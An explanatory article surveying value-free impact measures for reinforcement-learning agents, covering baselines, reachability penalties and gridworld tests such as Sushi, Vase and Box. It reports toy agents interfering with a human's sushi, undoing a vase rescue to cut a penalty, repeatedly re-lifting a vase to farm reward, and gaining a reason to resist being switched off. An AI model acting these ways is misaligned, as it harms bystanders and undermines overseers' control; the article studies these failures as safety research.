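# Do-no-harm constraints for AI that need no model of the user's values

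## What would a do-no-harm rule without human values look like?

A do-no-harm constraint is a rule that limits what an AI system may do to its surroundings while it carries out a task. In most attempts to write such a rule, either the designer lists the things the system must not damage or the system learns from people what they care about. A smaller body of work seeks value-free rules, which use no information about what the user (the person or group the AI acts for) wants or believes. These proposals penalise the system for changing the world or closing off options, or restrict it to familiar and reversible actions. Most of this work uses the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

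### The side-effects problem

An agent that optimises a reward covering only its task will accept major damage to the rest of its environment for even a tiny gain on that task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance.

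Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward a designer should write into a task part and an environment part. Designers find the task part relatively easy to write, since they built the agent for that task. The environment part has to cover everything else that could happen, and designers make most of their mistakes there.

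A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses two examples to show why a rule against side effects must still allow some damage. In one, an agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette. By default, the first agent will irreversibly break the vase and the second will irreversibly break the eggs. The first can avoid the vase by taking slightly longer, but the second cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. This distinction depends on what the task requires, not on how much anyone likes the vase, so a rule that doesn't refer to human values looks possible.

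### The basic terms, with one small example

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is a move the agent can make in one time step. Researchers usually assume that one available action is a *no-op*, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the *reward* is the number it receives for taking an action in a state. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%.

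The *value function* gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from a given state onward. A *Q-value* is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it first takes a particular action in that state and then acts as well as it can.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on the step that brings it to the far side of the room. The straight route through the vase takes three steps and the way round takes five. With a discount factor of 0.9, the straight route is worth 0.9² = 0.81, which is both the value of the starting state under the best policy and the Q-value of stepping forward. The Q-value of stepping aside is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and that of waiting one step is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. The robot therefore steps forward and breaks the vase, because the straight route is worth about 0.15 more than the detour.

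### Reward minus a penalty

The usual remedy leaves the task reward alone and subtracts something for disturbing the world. In the scheme of Krakovna and colleagues, an agent that takes action *a* in state *s* and arrives in a new state *s′* receives

*r*(*s*, *a*) − β · *d*(*s′*; *b*)

Here *r* is the task reward and *b* is the *baseline*, the state against which the designer compares the agent's effects. The baseline might be the starting state, or the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The *deviation measure* *d* measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and β sets the penalty per unit of deviation. Researchers call this kind of penalty an *impact measure*.

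In the vase example, suppose that breaking one object counts as a deviation of 1, that the penalty applies once, on the agent's first step, and that β is 0.3. The straight route is now worth 0.81 − 0.3 = 0.51, so the agent takes the detour, which is still worth 0.66. Breaking one egg to make an omelette worth 0.81 also nets 0.51, but the alternative is no omelette and no reward, so the agent breaks the egg. Any β between about 0.15 and 0.81 gives the desired behaviour in both cases.

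The formula separates the two cases by how much worse the alternative is, without any term for vases or eggs. This makes "unnecessary" a matter of degree. If the only way around the vase took nine steps, the detour would be worth 0.43 and the robot would walk through the vase. Whether it should depends on whether the vase is a supermarket jug or an heirloom, but the penalty is the same for both.

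The alternative to a penalty is a hard constraint, which forbids certain outcomes whatever the reward. Krakovna and colleagues grant that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid. As a general rule, they are too rigid. A ban on ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid making the omelette, however large the reward. A penalty allows an irreversible act if the reward is large enough, but this flexibility is dangerous because a large enough reward could also outweigh the penalty for a catastrophe.

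A penalty on impact and a fixed limit on impact can be similar in effect. Lindner and colleagues point out that the penalty weight β can act as a Lagrange multiplier, so that the best policy under the penalty is also the best policy under some fixed limit. A designer who picks β has then also picked a limit without stating it. Amodei and colleagues had suggested stating the limit explicitly, as a "budget" of impact for the agent.

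### Early proposals

The first detailed proposal, Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), used only constraints. Its title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. The paper deals with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting state to a goal. In one of its cautionary examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway.

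They proposed two commands, *dont-disturb* and *restore*. *Dont-disturb* takes a condition, for instance that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape, and bars the agent from any action that would make the condition false. The agent need not repair violations that already exist. Whenever the planner considers an action, it checks the action's effects against each condition. If they conflict, the planner can look for a way to prevent the violation, such as copying the file to tape before deleting it, and otherwise it must drop the action. *Restore* is a weaker command to clean up by the end of the plan, for example by recompressing any files the agent had to uncompress. *Dont-disturb* takes priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over *restore*, so an agent that can free disk space only by deleting valuable files should refuse.

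Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, which ranks all possible states of the world, but decided against it because it would require too much computation. A planner with a utility function has to look for the best plan, and in the worst case it must examine every one. They also recognized that some tasks legitimately use things up, as making an omelette uses eggs, which raises the question of how much the agent should use. They suggested adding a command to consume as little as possible, but noted that this too might force the agent to examine every plan.

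The two commands apply in any domain, but human values enter through the conditions that people have to write for them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, describes explicit lists of such conditions as labour-intensive, brittle and unlikely to scale. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that their planner had complete information about the starting state and that the agent was the only cause of change, and they listed relaxing these assumptions among the open problems.

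*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the question to machine learning. Amodei and colleagues argued that side effects are similar across very different tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a single general penalty might work for both, whether a designer defines it or the agents learn it from many tasks. They acknowledged that a penalty on change is a stand-in for harm to other people's interests: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

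Stuart Armstrong had been posting suggestions for impact measures for some years, with little follow-up. Research picked up only from about 2017, according to *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019). That year, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) set out the idea at length. The paper is concerned with very powerful AI, for which even "filter spam" is a dangerous goal, since shutting down the internet would achieve it. Its proposed agent maximises *u* − μ*R*, where *u* is the task, *R* is the penalty for impact and μ is the weight on that penalty. The paper caps *u* but not *R*, so success at the task cannot offset unlimited impact.

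Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the AI was never switched on. To define that world precisely, they imagine sending the switch-on signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the probable future if the signal got through with the probable future if it did not. The two futures always differ at the level of atoms, so the comparison needs a coarser description of the world. They proposed using millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is the largest difference between the probability of any combination of these variables' values with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. The variables need not matter to anyone, but they hope that no AI could seize great power without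 disturbing some of them.

Another of their measures is how much turning the AI on would change the expected score of any utility function in a large set. Choosing the set can still involve human values. One method they suggest, in a footnote, is to have a superintelligence pick functions that probably include everything humans may care about.

They also saw two obstacles to getting useful work out of such an agent. The first is choosing the weight μ. The natural approach is to start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until something useful happens. But a million steps might pass with no action, and the next might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. There may be no safe range at all, because the mere news that the AI had done something could alter economic policy or the future of AI research. The second obstacle is that people sometimes want a large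 impact, such as deflecting an asteroid. For this they proposed two AIs, one computing the horizontal aim of a laser and the other the vertical. Each plans as though the other were off, in which case the laser would miss and its own output would change almost nothing. With both on, the laser hits the asteroid. This fails if the AIs can move about and notice each other. The paper explores definitions and includes no tests of these ideas, but the comparison with an absent or idle agent became standard in later work.

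### Why leave values out?

The main argument for leaving human values out of a do-no-harm rule is that a designer most needs the rule when the attempt to teach an AI people's values has gone wrong and nobody has noticed. If the rule relies on that learned model of values, the same error disables it too. Basing the rule on values would also be difficult, because a measure that could tell good changes from bad ones in every case would already be a full account of what people want. An agent could simply pursue what that measure counts as good, and the separate constraint would be unnecessary.

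Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, explained why a simpler measure might suffice. Impact on everything people care about is complicated, but it can be no larger than impact on everything, which may be much easier to define. In an example from Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, an agent told to fill a cauldron builds a self-replicating robot that floods inhabited areas. An agent that avoids needlessly large effects of any kind would rule out that plan without knowing that floods are bad. Yudkowsky adds that aliens with very different minds could plausibly arrive at a measure that humans would also consider safe. He also says that crude versions fail. For example, a count of affected particles would be enormous for every action, because even a sneeze has a slight gravitational effect on atoms in distant galaxies.

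In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna described the research as "minimalistic value alignment", in which the agent may not do quite what people want but avoids catastrophe. She also doubted that a measure of impact could be both value-free and useful. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) likewise present low impact as an easier target than the full range of human values, but conclude that any meaningful measure depends on which changes people care about.

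### How much does a proposal need to know about people?

"Value-free" works better as one end of a scale than as a yes-or-no label. The survey by Lindner and colleagues includes methods at each of the first four levels below.

| Information about people | What the designer supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | A description of the possible states and actions | Counting how many states the agent can still reach |
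| Arbitrary goals | A set of goals, none of which need be the user's | Measuring how far an action changes the agent's ability to pursue each goal |
| Observed behaviour | Traces of what people have done | Inferring what people care about from how they have arranged their surroundings |
| Reports | People's answers, lists or instructions | Asking an overseer which features of the world the agent may change; the conditions in Weld and Etzioni's planner |
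| A full utility function | A ranking of all outcomes | Choosing the plan with the best outcome for the user |

A proposal can rank lower on this scale as described than in practice, because information about people also enters through choices that look purely technical. One such choice is how to represent the world. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how it is represented. A designer will tend to choose a representation that captures the changes that matter to people. Another choice is to assume that change is bad on average, which Amodei and colleagues defend on the ground that the status quo may already reflect human preferences. That assumption is reasonable in an office or a kitchen, which people have arranged to suit themselves, but much weaker where the user wants to get rid of the present state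 of things.

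## What should the agent's effects be compared with?

An impact penalty measures change, so it needs a baseline to compare the actual world with. Researchers have mainly used three: the world as it was when the agent started, the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted, and the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. A designer can specify any of these without asking people what they want, but they lead to very different behaviour, even in toy worlds a few squares across.

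### The starting state

The starting-state baseline is the simplest. The designer records the state of the world when the agent begins and penalises every departure from it. This works well when nothing else changes the environment, because the agent then caused every difference. If other people are present, the penalty also grows when they change something, so the agent can lower it by stopping them. Researchers call this *interference*. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna gave the example of a person about to eat a sandwich. After the meal nobody can do anything else with the sandwich, so an agent that gains from keeping options open has a reason to take it away.

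Krakovna and colleagues built a small test of this called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry human eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt, so the task itself gives it no reason to touch the dish.

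### Doing nothing from the start

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had chosen the no-op at every step. The human eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalized for letting it happen. Armstrong and Levinstein used an older version of this baseline, the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two versions differ slightly, since an idle agent can affect its surroundings just by being there.

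This baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. In a second test, called Vase, a vase travels along the belt and will break at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the baseline, the agent does nothing and the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If the penalty for that deviation is 1 point per step and 17 steps remain after the rescue, the agent loses 17 points by leaving the vase safely on the floor. It loses only a few by putting the vase back on the belt, because the penalty stops when the vase breaks, and it keeps the 50 points either way. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior called *offsetting*.

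### Doing nothing for one step

The stepwise inaction baseline removes that incentive by keeping the agent's real history up to the previous step and replacing only the last action with a no-op. Alex Turner and two co-authors introduced it together with attainable utility preservation (AUP), a penalty on changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. When the agent lifts the vase, it may be penalized once for the difference between lifting and not lifting. On the next step the vase is off the belt in both the actual world and the baseline, so there is no difference left for the agent to undo. The agent also has no reason to interfere with the sushi, because the belt moves on whether or not the agent acts.

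### Results in the toy worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tried every baseline with three kinds of deviation measure: unreachability (how hard it is to get back to the baseline state), relative reachability (how many states have become harder to reach) and attainable utility (the measure behind AUP). Most had a discounted version, in which a state counts as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there, and an undiscounted one, which depends only on whether the agent can get there at all. The researchers also varied whether the last two measures counted only losses or both losses and gains.

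The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values for every action in every state and updates an entry after each step. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It acted at random at first, then gradually less so, and in the last 1,000 episodes it always took the action with the highest estimated Q-value. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best. They averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds and scaled them so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour.

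| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty at all | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 with relative reachability or attainable utility | Performs well |
| Inaction | Near-optimal | 0 with discounted unreachability or relative reachability |
| Stepwise inaction | Near-optimal | Performs well |

In both tests, adding the wrong penalty made a mostly harmless agent reliably harmful. A poor choice of penalty weight does not explain this, since a score of 0 means that none of the eight weights did better. However, the weights were chosen using a scoring function that the agent never saw and that expressed what the designer really wanted, so they carry some of that information into a method that otherwise has none. The agents also had a perfect model of what would follow from a no-op, which a robot in a real kitchen would lack.

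Some combinations did not fit this pattern. In Sushi, the unreachability penalty with the starting-state baseline did not produce interference, but only because the agent can never return both itself and the sushi to where they began. The penalty was therefore at its maximum whatever the agent did, and did not affect its choices. Krakovna later said on the AXRP podcast that this was an artefact of the toy world.

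In Vase, some measures avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability did so when it counted only losses. An agent that has rescued the vase can still put it back and let it break, so it has lost no options and has no penalty to offset. Undiscounted unreachability avoided offsetting for the same reason. A discounted measure adds a small recurring penalty because the broken-vase state is now a few steps further away, and this is enough to make the agent undo the rescue. A measure that counts gains also penalizes the rescue, since an intact vase opens up new possibilities. Discounted attainable utility that counted only losses sometimes avoided offsetting, probably because learning had not settled.

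However, a penalty that ignores reversible changes would let an agent make a mess of a house as long as somebody could eventually tidy it. Krakovna and colleagues concluded that a designer who also wants to discourage reversible disruption should use the stepwise baseline.

Krakovna has since become less attached to the Vase test. In her first version, she told AXRP, the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again to collect more reward. She stopped this by arranging the grid so that an agent that put the vase back could never catch up with it. She now thinks the reward was badly designed, because the agent got it for lifting the vase rather than for the vase being whole.

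### A definition of interference

For some time, interference was described only through examples. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defined it by considering an agent that receives no task reward, only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects. The agent has an incentive to interfere if any policy then earns more than the baseline policy of doing nothing.

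The smallest example in "Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" has two states, *A* and *B*. The baseline policy moves irreversibly from *A* to *B*. An agent rewarded for being able to carry out future tasks would rather stay in *A*, from where it can reach both states. With a discount factor of 0.9, it stays unless the designer considers a future task in *B* at least ten times as likely as one in *A*. To remove this incentive, the agent gets credit for a future task only if an imaginary agent that had followed the baseline policy could complete it too. In the Sushi environment, the agent interfered once per episode without this filter and never with it. When a small neural network estimated the future-task reward, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the filter and 0.05 times with it.

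The proof that this works covers only deterministic worlds, where the same action always has the same result. Suppose a person walks into the room 10% of the time and knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. Averaging the cases gives a vase that is one-tenth broken, which is the wrong standard for both. The agent needs to know what would have happened on this particular occasion if it had done nothing. In a simulation, the programmer can find out by replaying the same random numbers with the agent idle. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

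### Delayed effects and the open door

The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, the vase is still intact one step later, so the agent receives no penalty. It receives no penalty when the vase hits the ground either, because by then the vase would break even if the agent did nothing at that step.

The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*. After each action, a program simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing further. One starts from the state the action produced, and the other from the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped it. If the action puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase breaks only in the first future, and the program penalizes the agent for the difference immediately. Turner's version compares the futures at a single later moment, so it misses anything that happens after that. Krakovna and colleagues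 compare them at every future step *k*, with weights (1 − γ)γ*ᵏ* that add up to 1, where γ is the discount factor. If the vase breaks two steps later and γ is 0.9, the steps from the break onward have a combined weight of 0.9² = 0.81. The penalty is then 81% of the penalty for smashing the vase outright, provided that the measure of difference is undiscounted and someone could still have saved the vase until it broke.

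Rollouts still miss some delayed effects, as Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 with the example of an open door. To go to the store, an agent has to leave the house through the front door. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent ought to close the door behind it.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout from the open door ends with a broken vase and the rollout from the closed door does not. The agent is therefore penalized for the vase immediately, and it cannot avoid this penalty because there is no other way to the store. Once it is outside with the door open, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so a broken vase has become the default. Walking on to the store adds no further penalty. Closing the door would save the vase, but it would not cancel the earlier penalty and might add another for departing from the new default. So the agent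 leaves the door open and the vase breaks.

The result is different with a baseline that runs from the start, in which the agent is still at home, the door is shut and the vase is whole. Closing the door prevents a deviation from this baseline, so the agent closes it.

Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) gave a more alarming version in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and then continues at constant speed unless it brakes. Further along the road, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The stepwise penalty counts the predicted collision against the car when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so the penalty would probably apply to braking.

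### Letting the agent undo its work

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both examples of offsetting. The agent opens the door only to get to the store, so people want the agent to undo the effects of opening it. Saving the vase is the purpose of the other task, so people want that effect to last. The stepwise baseline discourages both kinds of offsetting because it does not distinguish between them.

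This was the main reason Krakovna and colleagues returned in 2020 to a baseline that runs from the start. They accept that it permits offsetting and rely on the task reward to protect what the task achieved. In the Vase test, the designer would reward the agent for every step on which the vase is intact. If that reward is 2 points per step and the penalty is 1, the agent gets a net 1 point per step for keeping the vase safe and 0 for letting it break. They argue that this is a fair demand on the designer, who has to specify only what the agent should achieve, not everything it should leave alone.

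Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state and give reward gradually. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to resist being switched off.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a further difficulty with Krakovna. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, the purpose of the cure is everything that follows from people living longer, and no designer can write all of that into a reward. Compared with a baseline in which the AI did nothing, each extra year of life counts as a deviation. Krakovna agreed that such effects are hard to separate from side effects and said that the method might need some information about human preferences here. She still thought the stepwise baseline was the wrong choice, but said she had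 no good answer about which baseline was right.

Researchers have proposed several compromises. Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward, so that the rescued vase becomes part of the new default while the open door does not. This only works if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. Naiff and Goel consider having the agent plan over a limited time window and comparing the plan with inaction over the same window. The agent would then close doors behind it but would have no reason to reverse changes from long ago, which other people may have come to rely on. Bad offsetting could still happen within the window, and delayed harm could still appear after it. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a map of what causes what, to protect whatever follows from reaching the goal and let the agent undo the rest. Somebody would have to supply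 the graph, and the proposal leaves open how to handle tasks without a distinct goal.

The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it on the grounds that it penalises each action only once and never penalises inaction.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Every version of the inaction baseline needs a clear definition of "doing nothing". In a gridworld, the programmer supplies a no-op action. For a machine already in motion, a no-op can be the most destructive choice available. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road, where a no-op at any moment results in a crash. The stepwise penalty compares everything the agent does with that crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest "following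 the road" as a better default, but note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

A baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start does not always help. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver, where doing nothing from the start also ends in a crash. Experts could write a safe default policy for each such machine, but this takes a lot of work and isn't always feasible. They also find a related fault in rollouts, which assume that the agent does nothing after its next action. If that action is a jump, the simulated agent never prepares to land, and the penalty includes an accident that the real agent would have avoided. They recommend simulating what the agent would actually do afterwards, for instance by following its current policy.

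### When small acts have large effects

In a chaotic environment, tiny disturbances grow until they affect everything, so an agent may change next month's weather just by moving around. Lindner and colleagues argue that almost every action will then appear to have enormous effects under either inaction baseline. A high penalty weight stops the agent from acting, but a weight low enough to let it act may be too low to prevent real damage, as Armstrong and Levinstein feared. This is because the penalty cannot distinguish damage from the ordinary effects of chaos. Lindner and colleagues worry about this mainly where everyday actions, such as moving, have such effects. If only unusual actions do, such as firing a weapon, a heavy penalty is no great loss.

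Better prediction makes this problem worse. A simple robot doesn't foresee that its movements will alter the weather, so it doesn't count that effect, but a system with a powerful physics engine would count every consequence. Describing the world more coarsely helps only in part, because coarse descriptions still include the weather and an advanced system may develop finer descriptions of its own.

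Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities rather than single histories. If a storm next month is equally likely whether or not the robot moves, the robot has had no measurable effect on storms, even if the particular storms differ. They knew of no impact measure that did this. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the example of the person who knocks over a vase 10% of the time, where the mistake was averaging over chance events.

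Agents can also freeze simply because they get no reward for completing the task. In the training experiments of *RLVP* (2026), agents that were penalized but got no reward for the outcome had zero success on every seed, because the safest way to avoid a penalty was to achieve nothing. Restoring the task reward fixes this, but it would not help the robot in the chaotic world, whose penalty is large for useful and harmful actions alike.

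### Is a default already a judgement?

Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe. Bad things may happen while the agent is idle, but they are not its side effects because the agent did not cause them. Lindner and colleagues instead want a baseline in which the system harms neither its environment nor itself. One policy may meet both requirements for a cleaning robot that can stand still, but not for the car. Choosing a safe policy for the car requires deciding which outcomes are harmful, and a value-free rule was supposed to work without that information.

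The purely causal reading still requires choosing which version of "inaction" to use as the baseline. When a reader of Vika's post asked whether killing someone by not acting should count, Vika replied that if a person dies while an agent is undeployed, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. But suppose a hospital replaces its night nurse with a monitoring system, the system ignores an alarm, and the patient dies. If the baseline is the hospital without the system, the nurse would have answered, so the death is the system's effect. If the baseline is an installed system that does nothing, the patient dies either way and the penalty is zero. To choose between these baselines, somebody has to decide what the system is obliged to do for the patient. The same question arises when a formal definition of harm has to set a default level of well-being.

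Some proposals choose the default explicitly. In the discussion under the same post, Turner suggested training a simpler policy to serve as the default, which would help to encode "what should happen normally". *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes an insurance scheme for software agents in which each action carries a charge equal to its risk minus the risk of a "safe default". The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is preparing the payment for someone to approve. The parties fix these pairs by contract in advance, because an operator who could choose the default after seeing the charge would pick whichever gave the lowest charge. Chen also states that the charge has no unique correct value and depends on the default the parties choose.

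Even a default that nobody designed contains information about what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use what would happen without the agent as the dividing line between beneficial and detrimental performance. This default tends to suit people, they argue, because people have already shaped the world to their liking and would keep improving it, and because evolution has adapted their needs to what the world provides, such as oxygen.

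In a worked example from Marklund and colleagues, a point moves around a 48-by-48 grid on which people like some places and dislike others. Letting things run without the agent is worth about 7.8, compared with 0 for a course of events unrelated to human preferences. About 4.1 of that comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvements people would still make. An inaction baseline includes both parts, while a starting-state baseline preserves only the first. These numbers depend on the example's assumption that human activity tends to make things better. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking can reverse if human activity makes things worse, though they consider such cases contrived.

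## How can an effect be sized without saying which effects are bad?

Once a designer has picked a baseline, the deviation measure expresses the difference between that baseline and the real world as a number. The number should be larger for a smashed vase than for a cushion on the wrong chair, even though a value-free rule mentions neither. The early idea was to measure how different the two worlds look, but later measures compare what the agent can still bring about in each.

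### Distance between states

The most literal measure adds up how far every particle is from its place in the baseline:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = Σ*ᵢ* |*xᵢ*(*s*) − *xᵢ*(*b*)|

Here *s* is the state the agent has reached, *b* is the baseline state and *xᵢ* is the position of particle *i*. *Worrying about the Vase*, a blog post about side effects, points out that random motion throughout the universe would dominate this total, because the sum isn't limited to events on Earth. Distance is also the same in both directions, so, as Krakovna (2018) notes in *AI Safety*, an agent is penalized as much for saving a vase that was about to break as for breaking one that was safe.

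A coarser description removes the stray particles but leaves other faults. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) presents a set of test levels based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Its simple penalty grows as the grid departs from its initial state. In levels where new patterns kept appearing at random, the penalty made agents less safe, because they destroyed the new patterns to bring the grid back towards its starting layout. This happened partly because the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, and partly because destroying a pattern can count as an improvement under its measure.

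### Can the agent get back?

Unreachability replaces distance with the difficulty of returning. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[γ*ᴺ*]

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the policies the agent could follow. The penalty is then *d*(*s*; *b*) = 1 − *R*(*s*; *b*). If γ is 0.9 and the agent needs two steps to put a chair back, *R* is 0.81 and the penalty is 0.19. If it can never get back, *R* is 0 and the penalty is 1. With γ set to 1, *R* becomes the probability of ever getting back, so moving the chair costs nothing.

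Unlike distance, this measure distinguishes breaking a vase from saving one, because an agent can still break a vase it has saved but cannot restore one it has broken.

Being able to return to the initial state also gives a guarantee that requires no knowledge of what people want. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) includes a proof that keeping the initial state reachable limits how much the agent can lose on the true reward function, whatever that function is. Roughly, an agent that can get back to the start in ten steps can still do everything it could have done at the start, ten steps later. But many tasks make it impossible to go back, and the guarantee then does not apply.

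The penalty doesn't help in that case either, because it reaches its maximum of 1 with the first irreversible act and stays there. A cook who has broken an egg incurs no further penalty for setting fire to the kitchen. Krakovna calls this the "what the hell effect".

The Box gridworld from *AI Safety Gridworlds* shows this effect. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses 1 point per move. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back from there, but then ends up on the other side of the box. The agent can't restore the exact starting arrangement on either path, so both pushes get the maximum unreachability penalty and the agent takes the shorter path. Krakovna and colleagues found that unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, the same as no penalty,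 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour.

### Counting every state the agent has lost

Relative reachability asks the same question about every state, where unreachability asks it about one:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ*ₓ* max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

|*S*| is the number of possible states. For each state *x*, the formula compares how reachable *x* is from the baseline with how reachable it is from where the agent has ended up. It records any loss, ignores any gain, and averages over all the states. In Box, a cornered box puts every arrangement with the box elsewhere out of reach, while a box pushed to the right rules out far fewer. The agent pushes it to the right, and relative reachability scored close to 1 with all three baselines.

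As an example, a room contains three vases that nobody can repair. Each vase is either whole or broken, so the room has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations, ignoring the agent's position. All three vases are whole in the baseline, and γ is 1. While every vase is whole, the agent can reach all eight configurations by breaking the right ones. Once it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the four configurations in which that vase is whole.

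| Vases broken | Configurations still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Added by the latest vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 7/8 = 0.875 | 0.125 |

Relative reachability does distinguish one broken vase from three. But each further vase adds half as much penalty as the one before, because each breakage halves the number of states that can still be reached. The total penalty for *k* broken vases is 1 − 1/2*ᵏ*, however many vases the room holds. In a room with a hundred, breaking the first ten gives a penalty of 0.999, and breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues objected to unreachability because it gives the same penalty for one vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability gives twice the penalty for a hundred as for one, which is better but still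 far from proportional.

The shrinking penalty can change what an agent does. With the penalty weight β at 0.8, the robot that gains 0.15 by walking through a vase faces a penalty of 0.4 for the first vase and 0.2 for the second, so it goes round them. If its task has already forced it to break two, the penalty for the third is only 0.1 and the robot walks through it. A larger β would protect the third vase, but β has to double for each vase already broken. Protecting the eleventh as strongly as the first takes a β about a thousand times as large, which would probably stop the robot from doing anything that breaks a first vase, however useful. Discounting doesn't fix this, because with γ at 0.9 the totals for one, two and three vases, before weighting by β, are about 0.45, 0.67 and 0.77, so each vase still adds less than the one before.

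### What counts as a state?

The penalty also depends on how finely the designer describes each vase, even if the vase itself is the same. Suppose the description distinguishes ten places on the table where vase A can stand whole, and the agent can move it freely among them. Vase A then has eleven possible conditions, ten whole and one broken, and the room has 11 × 2 × 2 = 44 states. Breaking A removes 40 of them, for a penalty of 0.91, while the penalty for breaking B is still 0.5. If the description instead distinguishes ten arrangements of A's fragments and only one whole condition, breaking A removes 4 of the 44 states, and the penalty is 0.09.

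The measure is useless if the world is described too finely, because no agent could return every air molecule to its place, or too coarsely, because no action would count as damage if the whole world were a single state. On AXRP, Krakovna said that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. If people care whether a vase is green or red, the description must include its colour, but it can leave out the exact positions of the vase's molecules if nobody cares about them. She hoped that an agent trained on household tasks would learn such features for itself, and that designers could then define the penalty over them, but she had not tried it. Because people would set those tasks, the method would still use information about people, even if nobody asked them a question.

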